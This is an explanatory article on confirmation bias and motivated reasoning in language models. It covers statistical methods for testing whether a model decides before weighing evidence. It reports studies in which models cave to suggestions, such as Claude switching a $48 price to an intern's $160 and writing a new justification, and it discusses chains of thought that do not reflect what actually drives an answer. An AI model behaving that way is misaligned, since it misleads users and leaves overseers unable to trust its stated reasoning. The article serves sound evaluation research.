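# Confirmation bias in language models, and how to test whether a model decides before it examines the evidence

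## What it means to decide before examining the evidence

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking, reading or weighing evidence in ways that favour a position already held. Psychologists have documented it in people for decades. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can show the same fault, reaching a conclusion first and then arranging the evidence to support it. A tester can investigate whether a model did this on a particular question, but the finished text is weak evidence either way.

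Suppose a city council wants to know whether a 30 km/h speed limit reduces road injuries. Of the ten existing studies, seven found fewer injuries after the limit was introduced, and three small ones found no change. The council receives two reports. A reviewer wrote the first, examining the size and method of all ten studies before drawing a conclusion. The reviewer gave the three null results little weight because the studies were small. An advocate wrote the second, knowing that the council's leader had promised the limit. The advocate started by writing the conclusion, "the limit reduces injuries", and then looked for material to support it. The three null results didn't support this conclusion, and the advocate set them aside because the studies were small.

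Both reports end with the same sentence and give the same reasons for it. But if seven of the ten studies had found no change, the reviewer would have concluded that the limit does little, while the advocate would have found faults in those seven studies and still concluded that the limit works.

Nickerson's (1998) review of the psychological research, *Confirmation Bias*, makes the same distinction between weighing evidence impartially and building a case for a conclusion already drawn. Some of its findings suggest that readers have trouble telling the two apart. In a 1995 study by Baron, many people rated one-sided arguments higher than two-sided ones. Mock jurors who used the evidence selectively to build one story were also more confident than jurors who tried to weigh both sides, so readers can't rely on a confident tone to tell which approach was taken.

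### The conclusion at the bottom of the page

The best-known statement of the problem is a parable in *The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007) about two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Various signs help indicate which one. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely to carry a blue stamp. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever box's owner pays more. The owner of box B wins the bidding, so the arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and none that favours A.

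Yudkowsky argues that once the arguer has written down the conclusion, how often conclusions like it are true depends only on what caused the arguer to write it, which was the bidding. Nothing the arguer then writes above it can change that frequency, so an argument written after its conclusion adds no support for it. A curious inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes and then writes "85% probability that box B contains the diamond". This conclusion depends on the signs, because other signs would have led to another number.

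An argument written for a conclusion chosen in advance can still inform people. The blue stamp really is on the box, and anyone who did not know about it has learned something. Yudkowsky also means the parable as a caution about one's own thinking and warns against using it to dismiss other people's arguments. Many real cases are mixed. One reader, commenting under the essay, described a writer whose bottom line is "pencilled in" at 65 where an unbiased reading would give 45, and who moves to 55 after working through the arguments, half as far as the evidence warranted.

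### How a language model comes to hold a position

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A run is one fresh generation that carries over nothing from earlier runs.

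Everything the model has written becomes input for what it writes next. If the answer opens with "The limit works", the model generates every later reason with that sentence in its input, and the most likely continuation is a set of reasons that support it. This is partly why developers have models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before the final answer. Each written step becomes input for the later ones, so the model can work out something it could not have produced in one go.

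In a chain of thought, the reasoning comes before the conclusion, as it does on the inquirer's sheet, but the writer may still have decided on the conclusion first. The advocate could have written in the same order with the verdict already in mind. Similarly, a model's internal calculations may make one answer overwhelmingly likely before the model writes any reasoning.

A model can also lean towards an answer before it has seen any studies. Given only the question about speed limits, it already assigns some probability to "yes" and some to "no". This starting position can come from several sources. The training data probably contain a great deal about speed limits, and if most of it favours one answer, the model will too. The user's wording can also influence the model, as when "Why do 30 km/h limits work so well?" assumes that they work. So can an assigned role, such as press officer for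 a road-safety charity. Some of these influences deserve much more trust than others. A lean that comes from the training data may reflect real research, whereas a user's enthusiasm for speed limits is hardly evidence about injuries.

### Four terms, one set of studies

If the ten studies went to a language model instead of the two human writers, four different things could go wrong. People often use the names for these problems interchangeably.

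Suppose the model leans towards "the limit works" from the start, so it takes the seven favourable studies at face value and criticises the other three for flaws that the favourable ones share. This is confirmation bias, which Nickerson defines as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". The model needs no stake in the answer to show this bias. Nickerson stresses that people show it even when they are indifferent to the outcome. For instance, when asked to discover a hidden rule about numbers, they mostly try examples that fit their first guess. Psychologists also generally use the term for something unwitting, unlike the deliberate case a lawyer makes for a client. It is hard to say what "unwitting" would mean for a language model, so in testing the term has to describe behaviour only. The comparison with a lawyer still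 applies when a user asks for a persuasive essay, because a one-sided essay is then the correct output.

Suppose instead that the model leans towards supporting the limit because the user has mentioned campaigning for it and earlier training rewarded answers that users liked. If the model then reads the studies in a way that leads to the welcome answer, it is doing motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, from the goal of reaching a particular one. In people, "motivation" means a wish or preference about the outcome. In a model, a "favoured" conclusion is one that its outputs lean towards for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and the term does not imply that the model feels anything.

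Kunda's account also explains why motivated reasoning is hard to spot. People reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, so they search memory for facts and rules that support it. They then take the result for an objective judgement, unaware that another goal would have brought other facts to mind. Kunda also takes seriously a rival explanation from critics in the 1970s, that people may draw self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible. This alternative also casts doubt on almost every test of a model. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) treat the matter under honesty in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model Claude. They ask Claude to keep "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself" and want its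 visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that actually drives its behaviour.

Cherry-picking is a fault in how a model presents evidence, such as citing the seven favourable studies and leaving out three null results of comparable quality. LessWrong's glossary entry *Filtered Evidence* describes much the same thing, evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Cherry-picking doesn't require confirmation bias, since a model may weigh all ten studies fairly and then report only the side it found stronger. A model that cites all ten but holds the three null results to a harsher standard is showing confirmation bias without cherry-picking.

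In post-hoc reasoning, the model's answer is in effect fixed before it begins to write its chain of thought, so the reasons it writes do not produce the answer. This term causes the most confusion because it leaves open whether the studies influenced the answer. The studies may have determined it before the model began writing.

### Why a starting position is not yet a bias

It would be a mistake to conclude that an unbiased model has no opinion until the evidence arrives. Probability theory requires one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, is simplest when written in odds, where odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

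posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the belief before the evidence, and the posterior is the belief after it. The likelihood ratio, P(D | H) / P(D | not H), is the probability of the observation D if the hypothesis H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. A ratio of 1 means that the observation has no bearing on H. Nickerson reports that people often look only at the numerator. "Injuries fell after the limit came in" is what one would expect if the limit works. But if injuries were falling everywhere that year, one would expect it just as much if the limit does nothing, so the ratio is close to 1.

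*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky's sequel to the diamond parable, uses the example of a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three. A head is twice as likely if the coin is heads-biased, so each head doubles the odds that it is, and each tail halves them.

Suppose two observers watch a coin land heads three times. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is heads-biased, so the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The first observer has no reason to think either kind of coin more likely, so they start at 1:1 and end at 8:1, or 89%. The second knows that the coin came from a box with four tails-biased coins for every heads-biased one, so they start at 1:4 and end at 8:4 = 2:1, or 67%. They still disagree, but neither is biased, because both multiplied their starting odds by the likelihood ratio.

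A biased observer multiplies the odds by the wrong amount. A third observer starts at 1:1 but favours heads, doubling the odds for each head and dividing them by only 1.5 for each tail. Three heads and three tails should cancel out, but here they give 8 / 3.375, or about 2.4:1, so the observer ends up 70% sure of heads after seeing balanced evidence. The correct multiplier is known for a coin but is a matter of judgement for ten traffic studies, which is why it can be so hard in practice to tell a strong prior from a bias.

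The coin also shows what cherry-picking does to a reader. Someone flips it ten times out of sight, then announces that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. Yudkowsky's point is that the right response could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to announce. Starting from even odds:

| How the speaker chose | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a heads-biased coin |
|---|---|---|
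| Settled on flips 4, 6 and 9 before seeing any results | 8 | 89% |
| Wanted to argue for heads, and named three heads at random from those that came up | 1.4 | 59% |
| Named every head, so the other seven were tails | 1/16 | 6% |

The middle row shows the clever arguer. Its ratio is small because even a tails-biased coin gives the arguer at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time. It is above 1 because the arguer would sometimes have found too few heads. dkl9 (2023) makes this objection to the diamond parable in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, arguing that a convincing case is harder to build for a false claim than for a true one, so a convincing case is some evidence. That seems right, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument. The ratio gets closer to 1 as the arguer gets better and has more facts to choose from, and a fluent model with a search engine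 has a great many. The danger of being misled is also greatest for a reader who is new to the subject and hears only one side, and people who ask a chatbot questions are often in that position.

### Before the evidence and before the reasoning

"The model had already decided" can refer to two moments. The text contains, in order, the question, the ten studies, the model's chain of thought, and its answer. The model may have settled on its answer after the question but before the studies, or after the studies but before the first word of its chain of thought.

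An answer is the advocate's bottom line if it was fixed before the model read the studies and no studies could have changed it. A model can also settle on an answer after reading the studies but before writing its chain of thought, and that answer may be sound. The model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and that processing can be enough to compare ten results and favor one side. The chain of thought is then post-hoc and a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, but the answer still depended on the evidence and would reverse if the findings were reversed. A person does much the same when they read ten abstracts, see at once which conclusion they support, and then write out the reasons.

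Testers who confuse these moments can misread their results in two ways. If they find that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began, they may conclude that the model ignored the evidence, when the finding shows only that the written reasoning did not produce the answer. They may also call a model open-minded because its reasoning changes the answer, even though the reasoning could be pulling it back towards a position it held before it saw the studies.

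Research on people gives some reason to think that bias depends more on what happens before they read the evidence than on what happens afterwards. Kunda describes experiments by Tetlock in which participants who learned, before seeing the information, that they would have to justify their judgements to others were less prone to several biases, including giving too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who learned this after seeing the information, but before making a judgement, did no better than those who were never told. Language models are loosely similar, because most of them process text strictly from left to right. A role or a user's opinion placed before the studies can affect how the model processes each study, but the same words placed afterwards can affect only what the model does with the result.

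## Recording the model's starting position and its ordinary variation

To test whether a model settled on its answer before it read the evidence, a tester first needs to know how it answers without any. For the speed-limit question, the tester leaves out all ten studies and asks only, "Does a 30 km/h speed limit reduce road injuries? Answer yes or no." Because answers vary from run to run, the tester asks many times, opening a new conversation for each run. The model's starting position is the set of answers it gives and how often each one occurs. These results also show the model's ordinary variation, meaning how much its answers differ when nothing of substance has changed.

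### Asking without the evidence

Apart from the missing studies, everything should match the later test, including the model version, the standing instructions, the sampling settings, and whether the model reasons before it answers. Web search and memory have to be off because the model could otherwise find the studies itself or take an answer from an earlier conversation.

The reasoning setting is easy to overlook, but a starting position recorded with reasoning on is a poor baseline for a test with reasoning off, and vice versa. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened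 steadily as the harmful share rose.

Next, the tester rewords the question. "Do 30 km/h limits lower the number of people hurt on the roads?" is a harmless rewording, but "Why do 30 km/h limits work so well?" would be a planted cue because it hints at one answer. Rewordings should keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring, a useful standard from Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. It also helps to include a reversed version, such as "Do 30 km/h limits leave road injuries unchanged?", where "no" is the answer that favours the limits. This catches a model that tends to answer "yes" whatever the question.

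The order of the answer options should be varied too (reordering the evidence is a separate test). Half the runs should offer "yes or no" and half "no or yes". If the model picks "yes" in 80% of runs when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, its starting position is about 70% "yes", and the 20-point difference comes from the order of the options. Messing cites earlier work in which minor reorderings of the answer choices moved models by up to eight places in the rankings on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test.

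Some replies will be "it depends", and the tester should count these separately. If a model answers "yes" 20 times, "no" 5 times and "it depends" 25 times, leaving out the last group would give 80% "yes", when only 40% of all replies were "yes".

### Three ways to read the position

The share of runs that answer "yes" is the most widely usable measure because it works with any model that accepts questions, including one that reasons at length first. But it measures how consistently the model picks an answer, which can differ from how probable the model's reasoning makes that answer. If a model concludes on every run that "yes" is about 60% likely, "yes" is the better guess each time, so the share is 100%.

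If the prompt makes the model answer in its first word, the tester can look up the token probability of "yes" directly, which is more precise than estimating it from repeated runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this where possible because it removes the randomness of sampling. The method doesn't suit a model that writes a chain of thought before answering, because the answer's probability then mostly reflects the text just before it. Some developers also don't release token probabilities.

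Raw token probabilities can also be badly overconfident. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, corrected for this in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They used 40,000 questions with known answers to find the rescaling that best matched the model's confidence to its accuracy, then divided the model's raw scores (logits) by 3.3. On a two-option question, this lowers a probability of 97% to about 74%. A correction fitted to one kind of question may not work for another, and it can't be fitted to a question like the speed limit, which has no known correct answer.

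The third way is to ask for a number: "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the limit reduces injuries?" This can reveal the 60% that a yes-or-no question hides, and it works with any model. But the number is still generated text, so it varies between runs and wordings. It is also a weak guide to how firmly the model will hold the position. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), who ran a pricing experiment, warn in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* that a model can materially change its recommendation after a conflicting suggestion and express equal confidence in the new one.

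For most tests, it makes sense to use the share of runs as the main measure and collect a stated probability in separate runs. When the two disagree, as in the 60% example, the tester should report both. Testers with access to the model itself can also read its position from its internal activations.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Most of the variation comes from deliberate randomness in how the software picks each token, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower settings favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one.

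Setting the temperature to zero hides how likely the model is to give each answer, which is what the tester wants to measure. A model that gives "yes" a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% would both answer "yes" every time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and shows that doing so can also shift the average score. If a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between one-third and 1, its expected score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at zero.

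A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

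The cause is how computers round numbers. With limited precision, the order of a sum can change its result: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of the additions inside the model. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces similar differences to the number and type of graphics processors, and finds the problem is worst in reasoning models, where an early difference can grow into a different chain of thought. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the token probabilities can also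 shift, so even measuring them directly gives slightly noisy results.

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, doesn't solve this. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the sampling but not the arithmetic or the batching. Testers who run an open-weight model themselves can also replace the relevant operations with versions unaffected by batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts came out identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a popular program for running models. The model runs more slowly this way, and in one trial a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Repeatability is useful for checking someone else's results, but a repeatable answer is still only one draw from the distribution.

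### What fifty runs can show

Suppose the tester runs one wording of the speed-limit question 50 times and the model answers "yes" in 38 runs, or 76%. Another 50 runs would probably give a slightly different share. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range for the underlying rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.76), n is the number of runs (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 63% to 86%.

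The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 64% to 88%, which is close enough here. It is unreliable when p is near 0% or 100%. If the model had answered "yes" in all 50 runs, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, but 50 runs can't rule out a "no". The Wilson interval would be 93% to 100%. Miller recommends the familiar formula for tests with many questions, while *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for fewer than a few hundred data points, a range that includes 50 runs. The two recommendations conflict little in practice.

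Now suppose that a tester in a hurry asks once without the studies and once with them, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". Two independent runs disagree if the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round:

2 × 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.36

So even if the studies had no effect on this model, its answers before and after reading them would differ about 36% of the time and match about 64% of the time. A single pair of answers, matching or not, can't show whether the studies affected it.

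The interval also covers only the wording that the tester used. For example, six wordings with 50 runs each might give 38, 31, 44, 29, 45 and 37 "yes" answers, for a total of 224 out of 300, or 75%. Treating all 300 runs as independent gives an interval of about 70% to 80%. But the shares for each wording range from 58% to 90%, far more than chance would normally produce if the wording made no difference. If the tester treats each wording's share as one observation, the interval is about 61% to 88%. Hundreds more runs of the first wording would not have revealed this variation between wordings.

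The effect of prompt wording varies widely between tests. On MMLU, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt, but he also cites a study in which formatting alone moved accuracy by 76 points. In Messing's tests of safety and political judgements, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, mostly because they left out the variation from choices such as which model graded the answers. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies everything likely to matter, then spending the budget on whatever causes the most variation.

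### Choosing the number of runs and questions

For a single question and wording, the number of runs depends on the precision required. To estimate a share to within w either way, the tester needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

The worst case is p = 0.5, which takes about 96 runs for a margin of 10 points and 385 for 5 points.

Usually the tester wants to compare two shares, one without the evidence and one with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

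n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

Detecting a fall from 76% to 56% takes about 85 runs per condition, and detecting a fall to 66% takes about 320. With fifty runs, a tester can detect a large change of view but will often miss a modest one.

With many questions, the runs are no longer the only source of uncertainty, because another set of questions would have given another average. Miller splits the variance of the average into two parts:

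variance = (variance between questions + average variance between runs / K) / N

where N is the number of questions and K the number of runs per question. Take 100 questions with ten runs each, and suppose that the model's probabilities of "yes" are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance between runs is 1/6, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.6 points, half the correct figure. Raising the number of runs per question to 100 would lower the error only to 2.9 points, whereas doubling the number of questions would bring it down to 2.2.

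Related questions, such as ten about one report or six wordings of one question, also shouldn't be counted as independent observations. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question and treats the question as the unit of analysis.

A tester can gain a lot of precision by pairing, or comparing each question's share with the evidence to the same question's share without it, because differences between questions then largely cancel out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much this helps when comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The difference between the models had to be 11 points to count as significant without pairing, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and repeated runs. Wang's data all come from tests with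 correct answers, so a tester working with disputed questions should estimate the gain from a pilot.

A tester who looks at the questions one by one can mistake random variation for an effect of the evidence in two ways. First, if the evidence has no effect on any of 100 questions, about five will still show a "significant" change at the 5% level. A simple remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of questions, which gives 0.05% here. Second, averaging the size of the changes regardless of direction prevents random increases and decreases from cancelling out. With ten runs per condition, a model that answers "yes" 76% of the time will appear to change by about 15 percentage points per question on average, even if the evidence has no effect.

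Kaplan's null test is a good guard against both. The tester takes two separate samples from one unchanged model, runs them through the full analysis, and checks that the analysis finds no difference beyond chance. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it is also wise to alternate runs with and without evidence over the same period.

### How asking can create a commitment

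If a model gives its position, reads the studies, and is asked again in the same conversation, its first answer becomes part of the input for its second. Kumaran and colleagues tested how this affects the second answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it a second prompt with advice supposedly from another language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blank, and the prompt stated how accurate the adviser was. The researchers left the first answer visible to the model in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

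Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer added no information about the city. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed its answer in 18.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and 42.6% when it was hidden.

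The blank-advice condition with the first answer hidden measures ordinary variation, because the model gets no new information. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time in this condition, close to the 36% in the speed-limit example. When its first answer was visible and the advice was still blank, it changed only 0.7% of the time. A tester who saw only the 0.7% figure could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model held a firm opinion.

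Three further experiments looked for simpler explanations of the effect:

- To check whether the model was just copying, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes displayed the wrong number as the model's first answer. The model changed this planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real one, so it was still working on the question.
- Perhaps text in the prompt simply outweighs knowledge from training. The researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both there. The gap remained: 17.2% changed with the answer shown and 33.2% with it hidden.
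- When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model, the effect vanished, with 33.2% changing when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude from the last result that the model favours an answer because the model itself gave it. That may be right, but the reworded prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which could have made the answer less persuasive whoever wrote it.

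With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' rule would justify, and to supporting advice about 1.1 times as strongly. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.7, a confidence of 63%. A drop 2.6 times as large would leave the model at about 36%. Even advice described as 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, made Gemma switch more often than not when its initial confidence was below 77%. Gemma tended to keep its answer when it was visible, but it didn't give extra weight to advice that agreed with it. Kumaran and colleagues therefore don't call the effect confirmation bias.

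### A suggestion before or after the first answer

Cohen and Hage-Youssef, researchers at McGill University, studied commitment in a more practical setting. In an experiment hosted by the consultancy CRA, they collected more than 350,000 price recommendations for a premium T-shirt from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. They began as this section recommends, with 1,000 runs per model and no suggested price. Claude's recommendations averaged $63.71 and GPT's averaged $56.97, each with a standard deviation of about $5.

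They then added a suggested price from a named source, such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey. In some runs the suggestion came before the model's first answer. In others it came afterward, in a message that also asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" The table shows how often each model recommended exactly the suggested price.

| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude, before | Claude, after | GPT, before | GPT, after |
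|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 / $26 | 2.9% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $52 / $47 | 23.2% | 99.6% | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| $78 / $70 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 7.0% | 32.1% |
| $100 / $90 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| $160 / $160 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In one conversation, Claude first recommended pricing a shirt at $48 as a competitive price for a new brand. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to $160 and wrote a new justification that placed the same shirt in the luxury market.

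For GPT, the result depends on whether one counts exact matches or close ones. When the $70 suggestion came first, GPT rarely matched it exactly, but 85% of its recommendations were within $2 of it. When the suggestion came after GPT had answered, only about 69% were that close, even after five rounds of pressure. Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that both models move more when the suggestion comes later, but GPT did not when the suggestion was $70.

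The comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the later price suggestion came after the question "Are you sure?" That question alone may suggest to a model that its answer was wrong.

The experiment also shows why a tester should keep the whole distribution, not just the average. When McKinsey supposedly suggested $65, which was already Claude's median price, Claude's average barely moved. But the share of runs at exactly $65 rose from 33% to 68%, and the standard deviation fell from $4.72 to $2.91.

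Asking a model for its position first can therefore bias its later answer toward or away from that position. Gemma kept an answer it could see, while Claude changed its answer after a mild challenge. If a tester asks for a position, supplies the studies and asks again, the second answer may reflect the first answer or the repeated question as much as the studies.

The tester should therefore record the starting position in a separate conversation. In one set of runs, the model gets only the question. In another, it gets the question and the studies, with no mention of an earlier answer. The tester then compares the distributions of answers from the two sets, since no single run includes answers from both before and after the model saw the studies. Psychologists can't do this with one person, who will remember having answered, but a model starts each new conversation without the previous one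 in its context.

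## Comparing the change of view with the evidence

Suppose the model answers "yes" to the speed-limit question in 76% of runs without the ten studies and 84% of runs with them. The increase shows that the studies moved the model, but not whether they moved it far enough, because nobody knows the likelihood ratio for ten traffic studies. A tester can avoid this problem by using many questions and checking whether the model's starting positions predict how its views change, which they generally shouldn't if the model weighs evidence fairly.

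### Why fair changes of view average out to zero

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to "the limit works" and is about to read one more study. If such studies find fewer injuries 80% of the time when the limit works and 40% of the time when it doesn't, the chance of this favourable result is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%. It should raise the model's probability to 0.56/0.68 = 82%. An unfavourable result has a 32% chance and should lower the probability to 0.14/0.32 = 44%. The average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, is 70%, the same as the model's starting probability.

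This is the martingale property: the expected posterior equals the prior. If a model's expected posterior were 80%, there would already be reason for its prior to be 80%. The property only requires the average change to be zero, so the common summary that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its own next update is not strictly accurate. In the example, a rise is twice as likely as a fall, but the fall would be twice as large.

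### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test. For each question, they recorded the model's probability before reasoning (b) and the change by the end (Δb), then fitted a straight line through all the questions:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, which equals the covariance of Δb and b divided by the variance of b. If the average change is zero at every starting point, the covariance and the slope are both zero. A positive slope means that the model tends to become more confident in claims it already thought likely and less confident in claims it thought unlikely, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that its views tend to move back towards the middle.

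For example, suppose four claims start at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and end at 15%, 38%, 62% and 85%. The changes are −5, −2, +2 and +5 points, and the slope is 0.17. Any one of these changes could be a fair response to good arguments. Only the pattern across questions needs explaining, so the score can't be used to show that a model was biased on any particular question.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question:

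- forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, about events that the models could not have seen in training
- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against them
- whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper, given its abstract and the reviewers' arguments

A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning step by step and estimated the probability that each step expressed. Two human raters did the same for about 20 problems each, and their estimates correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72.

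The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups, which combined six models, three kinds of question and three system prompts. He et al. report average slopes of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. A slope of 0.103 means that two claims starting at 90% and 10% move about 8 points further apart. These figures are for each reasoning step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of thought.

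The paper-review average needs correcting because it ignores minus signs, and three of the 18 slopes were negative. With the signs included, the average is about 0.057.

All three negative slopes came from a prompt that should have produced the strongest entrenchment. It told the model to "exclusively emphasize arguments in favor of your existing belief". Another prompt asked for critical thinking and told the model to consider that it might be wrong. Averaging the published slopes over the six models gives:

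| Questions | No prompt | Critical thinking | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

Asking for critical thinking lowered the slope somewhat in forecasting and hardly at all elsewhere. Across all setups, He and colleagues report average slopes of 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 without one, a difference well within the margin of error.

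The one-sided prompt checks the score itself, because a measure of entrenchment should rise when the model is told to entrench. The score doubled in forecasting but fell to about zero in paper review, so a low score doesn't guarantee open-minded reasoning. It may have fallen because a model arguing only one side starts so close to 0% or 100% that it has little room to move further out.

He and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate each other. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate slopes were slightly negative, and none differed reliably from zero.

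### What else can tilt the slope

Errors in measuring the starting position push the slope down. Suppose a model's true position on a claim is 60% but the measurement happens to come out at 70%. If the model doesn't move and the second measurement is accurate, it will appear to fall by 10 points. Positions that come out too high therefore tend to be followed by apparent falls, and those that come out too low by apparent rises. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the slope this gives for a perfectly rational reasoner:

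slope = −σ² / (V + σ²)

Here V is the variance of the true starting positions and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If the standard deviation is 25 points for the true positions and 5 points for the error, the slope is −0.038. The average slope in forecasting is equally large but positive, so errors of this kind would have hidden some entrenchment in He and colleagues' results.

The remedy is to use one measurement to predict the change and a different one to calculate it, so that the same error doesn't enter both. Akke and colleagues used the belief from one step earlier as the predictor. On a simulated rational reasoner with noisy measurements, this moved the slope from −0.035 to +0.002. A tester with 50 runs per question can do something similar by splitting them at random. The "yes" share in the first 25 runs (b₁) serves as the predictor, and the share in the other 25 (b₂)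 serves as the starting point for the change:

corrected slope = Cov(b_after − b₂, b₁) / Cov(b₂, b₁)

An underconfident start raises the slope, which is a more serious problem because it looks just like entrenchment. Suppose a model gives some claims a 60% probability and others 40%, but 80% of the first group and only 20% of the second are true. It then receives evidence that settles every question, and responds to it perfectly. Its average probability rises from 60% to 80% for the first group and falls from 40% to 20% for the second. The change goes from −20 to +20 points as the starting probability goes from 40% to 60%, so the slope is 2. This is about twenty times the ChangeMyView average, even though the model handled the evidence without bias.

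The martingale property describes what a reasoner should expect given its own probabilities. The score uses actual outcomes, so it also tests whether the initial probabilities were accurate. Models do sometimes seem to start out underconfident. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that several models made less extreme forecasts than prediction markets, even though their prompts included market data. Overconfidence has the opposite effect and makes the slope negative. If claims rated 90% are true 70% of the time and claims rated 10% are true 30% of the time, conclusive evidence gives a slope of −0.5.

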